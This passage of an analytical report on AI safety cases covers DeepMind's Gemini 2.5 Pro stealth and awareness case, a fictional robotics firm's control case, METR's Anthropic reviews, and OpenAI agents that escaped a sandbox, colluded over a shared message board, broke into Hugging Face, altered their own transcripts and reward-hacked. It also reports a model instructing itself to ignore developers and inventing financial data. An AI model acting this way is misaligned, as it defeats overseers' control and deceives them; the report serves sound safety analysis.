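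The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and its doubts more openly than most developers do. They also judged the case by the standard suited to a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only a research exercise, some of the criticism is too harsh, such as the complaint that it lacks numerical risk targets and a hazard log, but the argument still has the same gaps.

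### Undefined terms and a missing system

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper. In another paper, it had described severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity and had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they chose their own and counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also did not precisely define "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness".

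The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google. The two carry very different risks, because Google has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A reader also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and scaffolding.

The reviewers therefore described the system themselves. Their description has 11 components, including the person who sets the task, the person who approves the work, the memory, the software that gives the model access to tools, and the safety monitors. DeepMind tested only the language model, but the other components could supply what it lacks. A prompt might include details of where the model is running and who is watching it, and the scaffolding might combine steps that each look harmless. The model could then fail every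 test of stealth and awareness while the deployed system had enough of both to cause harm. The coding agent's case addresses this problem with claim C6, that the deployed system is the tested one, but DeepMind's case has no such claim.

The period of validity was also vague. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers point out that developers are working to improve planning, awareness of context and the ability to model other minds, because these make a product more useful. Developers whose safety case depends on the absence of such abilities need to specify what observation would invalidate it.

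### What the tests measured

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and hide what it had done. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. It did poorly on a longer test of strategic rule-breaking too, but a model might fail that test because it plans badly.

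The reviewers think the remaining two tests count weakly against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected, although this may measure persuasion more than stealth. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the sequel to the review, adds that the comparison between the model and humans is reversed on two of the five tests. DeepMind had few human scores to compare with, and they varied a lot. So 1.2.1.2, which looks like the most solid kind of premise, holds for some of the tests and is doubtful for others.

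The reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the 11 awareness tests. In nine of the 11, the model has to notice that it can't complete a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is 1.5 times as likely to fail a test if it lacks awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds that it lacks awareness by 1.5¹¹, or about 86, while three would multiply them by only 3.4. Someone who started at 50 per cent would reach 99 per cent after eleven failures and 77 per cent after three.

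Even this assumes that failing the tests is evidence of low awareness. DeepMind's tests record whether a model changes the file, repairs the tool or reads the log. A model without situational awareness would fail, but so would one that understood its situation and chose not to act on it. A model that was aware but bad at using tools might fail too. The argument may also be circular, because a model with modest awareness could recognise a test of awareness and have a reason to fail it. DeepMind named deliberate underperformance as a limitation but took no measures against it. The experiments on underperformance described earlier show that such measures exist, though none is conclusive.

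The reviewers rated the support for six claims in this half of the argument on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They rated it "moderate" for the claims that the stealth tests reflect real stealth, that the model did worse than humans on them, and that it failed the awareness tests. They rated it "weak" for the claim that failing the awareness tests means lacking awareness, and for the two conclusions about actual use, that the model lacks stealth and that it lacks awareness.

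Two members of the team weighed the evidence using Bloomfield and Rushby's formal method to reach these ratings. They published no numbers because the probabilities the method requires would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". They still think the method is worth trying if a team has the time.

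That verdict is understandable because the weighing covered only claims about what the model can do, which already had some evidence. The three premises with no real evidence are all in the other half of the argument, and a reviewer can find them by reading it.

### Two disasters without stealth

Claim 1.1.1.2 is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so one counterexample would refute it. The reviewers offer two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a single change from reaching a powerful system, without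 anyone at the company needing to hide anything.

Whether these events refute the claim depends on definitions that DeepMind left open. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's exceeded it, but DeepMind wrote of significant harm to humanity, and the loss may not count as that. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was thinking of sabotage.

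The counterexamples are still a serious problem for the argument. A saboteur could submit the same faulty update on purpose and would only have to pass for a careless colleague, which takes far less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of. The reviewers say that the claim is not established but do not call it refuted, and this seems right.

The reviewers also looked for routes to severe harm that would require neither ability. In one hypothetical scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to production. The agent changes some settings, automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change. Google's cloud service then fails for hospitals and airlines during a normal increase in traffic. The agent only needs to be able to write code. Such an outage would contradict DeepMind's top-level claim as worded, which covers severe harm of any kind, but not a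 claim limited to scheming. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other routes.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

The review traced weaknesses to individual claims well, without harm having to occur first. An engineer at DeepMind who wanted to repair the case could look up each of the 20 doubts under the claim it affects. But most of these doubts show only that a claim lacks support, not that it is false. AI systems may still resemble humans in every way that matters for oversight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have lacked both abilities. The reviewers came closest to finding false claims with 1.1.1.2, which depends on the meaning of "severe harm", and 1.2.1.2, which depends on how one combines five tests with conflicting results.

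DeepMind's case has two legs, one for stealth and one for awareness, and lacking either ability is supposed to be enough to rule out severe harm from scheming. The stealth leg has five premises (1.1.1.1 to 1.1.1.3, 1.2.1.1 and 1.2.1.2), and the awareness leg has three (1.1.2, 1.2.2.1 and 1.2.2.2). The legs share no written premise. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had caused severe harm by scheming, at least one premise in each leg would have been false, provided that the steps in both legs were valid. The smallest possible explanations would have been 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of false premises, with one premise from each leg. An investigator could have learned from the review which premises had the least support, but not which pair was to blame.

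She would also have had to look beyond the written claims. Suppose the model had both abilities and deliberately failed the tests. In the awareness leg, 1.2.2.1 would then be false, because a model that failed the tests would have the ability. In the stealth leg, all five premises could still be true, since the tests could be good and the model would really have scored below humans. The missing warrant is that the model tried. The reviewers filed this doubt under 1.2.1.2, the claim about the scores, although the scores could be accurate. If DeepMind had written "the model tried" into both legs, that claim alone could have explained the failure. The same is true of the premise that the tested model has the same abilities as the deployed system.

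The two legs share at least two premises, and the reviewers had serious doubts about both premises. The legs still look independent as written, which is a reason to add missing warrants before anything fails.

### A robotics firm inherits the case

In August 2026, Bloomfield and Stephen Barrett, who had led the review, published the sequel with four colleagues. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. It hopes to use DeepMind's case as part of its own safety case, much as a carmaker relies on a supplier's safety documents for a brake controller.

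This did not work, partly because DeepMind's threshold for harm was far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to avoid any death or any loss above $10 million. RobotCorp also inherited the case's unresolved defeaters. Most importantly, DeepMind's argument was about a model under Google's oversight, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. The sequel therefore suggests that DeepMind's "inability case" was really a control case, which relies on outside measures to keep a capable system in check.

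RobotCorp's new top-level claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team split this allowance among three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|
| People who misuse the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming | 1 in 40,000 |

The shares add up correctly, but nobody derived the total from anything. The draft then divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, such as its finances. It allots the whole 1 in 40,000 to the first, so any harm expected from the second would push the risk from scheming over its limit. The writers say they have not yet settled this division.

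No one could test the 1 in 40,000 figure directly, because that would require 120,000 clean trials, or 30,000 years of operation if each trial is a three-month deployment. RobotCorp instead relies mainly on two layers of protection. Oversight of the code should catch harmful changes before they enter the product, and physical limits on the robots should prevent injury if a harmful change gets through.

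The inherited case included a warrant that human oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. RobotCorp withdrew it, though the team had not found it false. They objected that it is hard to prove wrong, because it contains no quantity and no measurement counts for or against it, and that an argument that cannot fail does not help the case. They kept the warrant in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed.

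In its place, RobotCorp claims that its oversight will catch at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that a specified adversary would attempt, without raising too many false alarms. The adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes. Engineers can test the claim by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through.

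Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes one attempt in three months, that E is 99 per cent, and that the robots' physical limits fail to stop 1 in 400 of the harmful changes that get past the reviewers. If the layers fail independently, the risk is 0.01 × 0.0025, or 1 in 40,000. At 95 per cent confidence, about 300 planted changes without a miss would support the figure for oversight, and 1,200 clean trials would support the figure for the physical limits. This is far more practical than testing the overall risk directly, which would take about 120,000 deployments without harm. But if the agent makes 20 attempts, the risk rises to about 1 in 2,000. The planted changes are also a fair test only if whoever writes them is as inventive as the agent.

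Withdrawing the warrant changed the status of many other doubts. The sequel lists ten defeaters about oversight. Four are reasons to doubt that a human reviewer can outwit the agent, for instance because it writes more code than anyone can read. RobotCorp's new argument does not depend on a reviewer outwitting the agent, so the team cancelled all four. The team answered three more, about timing, with separate measures, such as removing all of the agent's recent work from the product once anyone confirms that it has schemed. The team left one untreated, partly cancelled another, and left the last for the physical limits to address.

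At least one of the cancelled doubts reappears elsewhere in the draft. The team cancelled the worry that the agent's descriptions of its own changes might sway reviewers, because reviewers will not see the agent's explanation on a first reading. But according to a later entry, the framing of a change can steer a reviewer's attention even then. A company that withdraws a claim should therefore search the whole case for the doubts attached to it, because some may also apply to the claim that replaces it.

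RobotCorp has gathered no evidence for the new oversight claims, so the team changed the decision that the head of product development has to make. The decision is now whether to keep paying for the controls and tests that might justify deploying the agent later, rather than whether to deploy it. The draft still contains the inability argument as a third argument, though its writers expect to remove it. The firm is fictional and two of DeepMind's critics helped to write the sequel, so the sequel gives no independent support for their criticisms. It does show that people can replace a claim because it is untestable, without first finding out whether it is true.

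### METR's reviews of Anthropic

DeepMind's reviewers had to work from a published paper. METR has had more access to Anthropic, which writes risk reports that resemble safety cases. This access first led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and it showed METR unredacted drafts of the report. METR agreed with the assessment.

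In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the public version to follow the second. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although the risk may well have been as low as Anthropic believed. Even with access to non-public material, METR had reached the same kind of finding as DeepMind's reviewers.

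Anthropic does not have every report reviewed in this way. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

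## Worked example: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Unlike in the DeepMind case, harm occurred and investigators had detailed records of it. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for the tests, so anyone tracing the failure to particular claims must first work out what those claims were.

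### From the first warnings to the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

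OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, who published their findings on the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

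| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, helped by notes that agents have left for one another on a shared internal service. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test take control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The service breaks down under the agents' traffic. Staff discover the intrusion, fix the flaw and rebuild the service. |
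| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it links its own agents to the break-in. |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

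### Reconstructing the argument

OpenAI's technical report describes the controls around the tests but doesn't mention a safety case. The company's rules may not have required one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. It isn't clear whether a research model under test fell into the second group.

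The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, and OpenAI never put it in this form. The top-level claim is that the tests will not harm anyone outside OpenAI.

| Leg | Claim |
|---|---|
| Containment | R1. No agent working alone can get past the network controls. |
| Containment | R2. The agents have to work alone. |
| Monitoring | R3. If agents go out of bounds, an alert comes before they harm anyone. |
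| Monitoring | R4. Staff who receive such an alert stop the test. |
| Conduct | R5. The agents keep to the tasks and rules they are given. |

Since each leg is meant to be enough by itself, the break-in shows that R5 is false, that R1 or R2 is false, and that R3 or R4 is false. The diagnosis method described earlier therefore gives four smallest explanations, each containing three false claims.

This assumes that OpenAI was relying on all three legs, but it may have been relying on containment alone. The company had left out the system prompts (standing instructions) that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds. It monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to research tests. In its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

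If containment was the whole argument, it rested only on R1 and R2, and better monitoring and better conduct would add to the case rather than correct it. A written case would have settled which reading is right. The five-claim version is more useful for examining the evidence because the two reports of 26 August cover all five claims.

### Evidence for each claim

OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and the outside investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer report answers only seven questions, which the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how the agents' behavior arose in training, or whether the planned remedies were adequate.

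| Claim | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R1. No lone agent gets out | False | Describe agents reaching the internet, but did not assess the controls |
| R2. Agents work alone | False | False |
| R3. An alert comes in time | Detected the activity six days after the attack ended | Did not examine |
| R4. Staff stop the test | Staff let a test continue after an alert in June | Did not examine |
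| R5. Agents keep to the rules | False, and encouraged by training | False, but did not examine training |

The evidence against R2 is the strongest. Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

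R1 is harder to judge, because once agents cooperate, one agent's success may depend on help from others. OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to separate the two claims. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, but the first confirmed message on the rebuilt service came 16 hours later. Unless they had a channel that nobody has found, they got out before they were cooperating, so R1 was probably false as well. They may still have benefited from earlier cooperation, because OpenAI reports that the research model had been in training while agents were using an earlier message board and an earlier route to the internet.

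Monitoring claim R4 failed in June, when the alert came but staff did not stop the test, even though the responders had worked out that the agents were using the service to exchange messages. The other monitoring claim, R3, failed in July, when OpenAI did not detect the activity until the 19th. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and an internal team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access as early as May. All the evidence about R3 and R4 comes from OpenAI itself, which is a weakness, although a company has little reason to invent failures of this kind.

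Both reports treat R5 as false. The instructions told each agent to exploit one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one agent that judged another agent's uploads malicious and refused to take part.

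All five claims therefore seem to have been false, so each of the four smallest explanations is incomplete.

### How far to trust the records

These findings depend on records that some of the agents had tried to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

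OpenAI's account is more reassuring, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any lies from the model, but they were not confident they would have noticed them.

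The evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in is better. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored outside the company. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies' records would still match even if every transcript were unreliable.

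OpenAI's control over the outside investigation is another reason for caution. The company chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also spent only six days on site. Another LessWrong comment argued that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation on these terms, and that investigators should have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US air crash.

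### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI classifies the attack as reward hacking, which means obtaining a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to their tasks.

Wijk and colleagues disagree about the motive. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

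The difference affects how the tests should be repaired. Keeping the answers off Hugging Face would have removed the agents' reason for going there if they wanted answers, but would have made little difference if they wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence, because they traced the attack through the agents' messages and showed that many agents considered the answers useless. Still, the 700 agents need not all have had the same motive. One agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work on cheating but was not a main coordinator of the attack, also hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace its task with an easier one.

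Neither motive explains why agents were looking for a way to cheat. Part of the reason seems to be that many tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of them cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

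The cause of this striking difference is unclear, because an agent with an impossible task also keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. To separate the two effects, testers would have to vary the tasks and the working time one at a time.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found in past records that probing of forbidden systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Rewards for cheating could explain the increase, but so could the model's growing ability to find ways into those systems. Retraining the model without those rewards would help tell these explanations apart.

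The outside investigators could not run the kind of replay used for the coding agent, because OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. In a related experiment after the incident, OpenAI tested a model with the software and system prompt from its commercial products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. The agents' conduct therefore depended heavily on the software and prompt they ran with. This does not rule out training as a cause, since a good prompt can restrain a tendency that training has produced.

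METR had earlier said that a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public still has only OpenAI's account of both points.

### What the remedies show about blame

OpenAI changed its practices in security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response, which together cover all five reconstructed claims. An outsider could take this as an admission that every claim was false, but it could equally mean that OpenAI didn't know which claims had failed and so made changes relevant to all of them.

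The remedies are poor evidence about which claims were false, because they are consistent with both explanations and a cautious company might strengthen even a control that had worked. The evidence against each claim comes from the timeline, the messages and the handling of the alerts.

When OpenAI made its first repair, in early July, it defined the cause too narrowly. Staff found that agents had exploited a flaw in the shared service, using a password that OpenAI had given to every agent. They blocked that route, withdrew the password from new work, and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again by a different route within two days of the rebuild.

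The repair addressed a real fault, but R1 required that there be no other way out, and R2 required that there be no other way to communicate. Nobody had addressed R5 at all. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its importance. Once the staff had an explanation for the breakdown, they restarted the tests while several other claims were still false.

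Several of the false claims may have had a common cause, which is that OpenAI underestimated its agents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that models had become capable faster than the company expected. This could explain why the network controls were too weak, why nobody had guarded against cooperation, and why staff thought the June test could safely continue. A written premise that the agents were no more able or persistent than the controls assumed would have made this connection visible. Underestimating the agents would not explain R5, however, because a very capable agent that kept to the rules would have done no harm.

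People outside OpenAI have also disagreed about what to blame. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security measures would have prevented many of these incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI saw a failure of alignment as much as of security. Both views can be right, because the agents' conduct could be unacceptable even if better security would have stopped it.

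Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested one of its remedies, a new monitoring system, by replaying the July records through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the new system would have made R3 true in July, but weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in this one.

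The replay cannot test R4, since staff also received an alert in June but let the test continue because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. A rule change matters more for that claim. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), if an alert suggests a serious breach, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

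### Incidents with simpler causes

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for passwords that would give it access to financial data. When it could not get the data, it made up the figures. In a third, agents in training used the same internal service as a message board.

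Chen attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and unexpectedly fast progress. This explanation may be true of all six, but it is too general to show which claim was false in any one of them. A model that invents earnings figures and a group of agents that share a message board probably went wrong for different reasons.

A later incident was much easier to trace. On 20 September, a model in training got through a misconfiguration in OpenAI's DNS, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家).

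Anthropic could also connect breaches by its models to how the evaluations were configured. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

A faulty setting is relatively easy to find because someone can compare it with what the engineers intended. They can then correct it and check that the route has closed, without needing a theory of why the model acted as it did. Investigating quickly also helps. In September, staff examined the system while the training run was still under way, whereas in July they had to reconstruct events from files that agents had already tried to alter.

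However, a misconfiguration explains only how a model got out, so investigators who stop there won't learn whether its conduct was also at fault. That depends on what the model had reason to think it was allowed to do. If a test's instructions tell the model to attack an address that, by mistake, leads to a real company, the model may have followed its rules, in which case the containment claim would be false but the conduct claim true. If the model knew it had left the test and carried on, both claims would be false.

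OpenAI has set deadlines for reporting future incidents. Any employee can flag one, and the company promises to publish simple incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex incidents, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. Early publication will help outsiders learn what happened, but working out why a model behaved as it did may take weeks or months.

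### OpenAI's new rules for safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for documenting why a training run is safe. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

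The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, which correspond to the three parts of the reconstructed argument. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), on the news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissenting report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

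Other requirements would help an investigator directly:

- The company stores transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can change them.
- Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.
- Teams have a plan for halting all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.
- After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, for example by removing one element of the training and repeating it.
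- OpenAI publishes the conclusions when the investigation ends.

The experiments are the most promising addition because they could test whether rewarding cheating caused the agents' conduct. The review of old training records could only suggest that it did. The experiments would require the company to keep a dangerous model, or an earlier version of it, in a form that researchers can safely use.

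The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule requiring safety cases only for training runs might not have applied. OpenAI's November post goes further and describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

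The November post also explains which protections matter most at each stage. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of a model's alignment. Once a model has wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. An investigator could then tell whether a false claim about a model's conduct had been central to the decision or only a backup.

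OpenAI wants several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm, but the layers may not fail independently. In July, agents used one shared service both to communicate and to reach the internet, so a single component undermined R1 and R2. The new arrangements could also share a weakness, because OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes and uses AI systems to investigate alerts. If those models miss the same problems, containment and monitoring could both wrongly appear sound.

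Neither Wallstreetcn nor The Indian Express mentions any requirement in the guidelines to write out each claim and warrant, record how confident the assessors are in each, or mark the premises that several protections share. Without such requirements, a document could describe excellent sandboxes, monitors and training methods and still not show an investigator what would have to be false for a model to break into another company.

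The rule about pausing also doesn't cover when to resume, which is the harder decision. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, and several evaluations stopped while staff repaired it. The tests resumed two days later because the repair seemed to have solved the problem. A plan for halting a run would have changed little at that point. Staff needed a rule for deciding which claims the intrusion had put in doubt and what evidence they should have for each before restarting.

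## Deciding what to withdraw and building cases whose failures can be traced

Once the coding agent has deleted the customer table, the company can stop relying on its safety case without knowing which claim was false. It had claimed that the agent would make no unauthorised change in six months (T), and the agent has made one. The company should remove the agent's access to the production systems that day and investigate afterwards. It needs to trace the failure to a particular claim only so that it can repair the case and restore access.

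The decision is harder if there has been no incident, but a test has refuted C5 (the scoring was right) or a reviewer has found C1 (the list of abilities covers every route) unsupported. T may still be true, but unless another leg supports it, the company has lost its reason for deploying the agent. A short pause does little harm compared with a damaged customer database, so the company should usually pause the agent while it checks.

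### Withdrawing, narrowing and replacing

The company can withdraw the whole case, narrow its scope, or replace a claim. Withdrawing the case requires no diagnosis, because the agent loses its access whichever claim was false, but the company gives up all the useful work the agent would have done.

The company might narrow the scope by letting the agent edit only a test website. If the website has no connection to the production systems, the company can do this without diagnosing the failure, because none of the seven possible errors would let the agent reach a live table. Only keeping the agent away from databases is riskier, because a model that held back during testing (C3) could still damage something else.

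Replacing a claim requires the most knowledge. Suppose the 100 clean replays are conclusive, so at least one of C3, C6 (the deployed system is the tested one) and C7 (abilities will not grow) is false. The company decides that the agent learned too much at work. It starts wiping the agent's memory every night, rewrites C7 to match, and leaves the other claims alone. The first reviewer's original doubts about C3, C6 and C7 were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03. Her probability that C3 or C6 is false is now

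(1 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.78

So by her figures, the repaired case has at least a 78 per cent chance of still containing a false claim.

The company could avoid most of the diagnosis by writing a new argument that uses none of the suspect claims. For example, it could give the agent a copy of the production systems to work on and have an engineer apply each change by hand. The new case would rest on the separation between the copy and the original and on the engineer's care, regardless of the agent's abilities. These premises may also be false, but the company can test them without finding out what was wrong with the old ones. This is probably the better choice when redesign takes little work and the suspect claims are hard to test.

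A reasonable rule is to resume only when new evidence has cleared each suspect claim or the new case no longer uses it. OpenAI would not have met this rule when it restarted its tests on 7 July, after blocking one route out of the sandbox.

### Telling a repair from an excuse

Quine held that people can keep any claim by changing enough others, and he thought they tend to choose the revision that disturbs the fewest of their existing beliefs. This habit is sensible in science, where a well-tested law deserves more protection than a doubtful measurement. It is less reliable for safety cases, because the smallest revision is often to a definition. For example, the company could add a sentence saying that any change made with a valid password counts as authorised. If the agent had used a password it found in a file, T would then be true again and the company could keep all seven claims, but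 the agent would be just as dangerous.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a stricter test in 1970. A theory changed to deal with a counterexample should make new predictions, and at least some of them should turn out to be right. A change that only removes the counterexample is ad hoc. The new definition of "authorised" is ad hoc because it makes no new predictions that anyone could check.

Suppose the company instead blames C7 and says the agent learned how to get round the access controls from its own notes. This explanation predicts that a copy of the agent will make unauthorised changes in a replay if it has those notes but not if they are removed, and that other agents with similar notes will have tried the same thing. Nobody knew whether these predictions were true when the company proposed the explanation. If engineers confirm them, wiping the memory is a genuine repair.

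Some true explanations predict very little. For example, an administrator may have left an access route open for one afternoon, and that may never happen again. The explanation still predicts that the access log for that afternoon will show an open route, which counts as a new prediction if nobody has read the log yet. Lakatos also allowed scientists to keep a struggling theory for years in case it recovered. A company can keep investigating indefinitely, provided the agent is kept off the production systems until somebody has tested the predictions.

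### Stating in advance what would withdraw each claim

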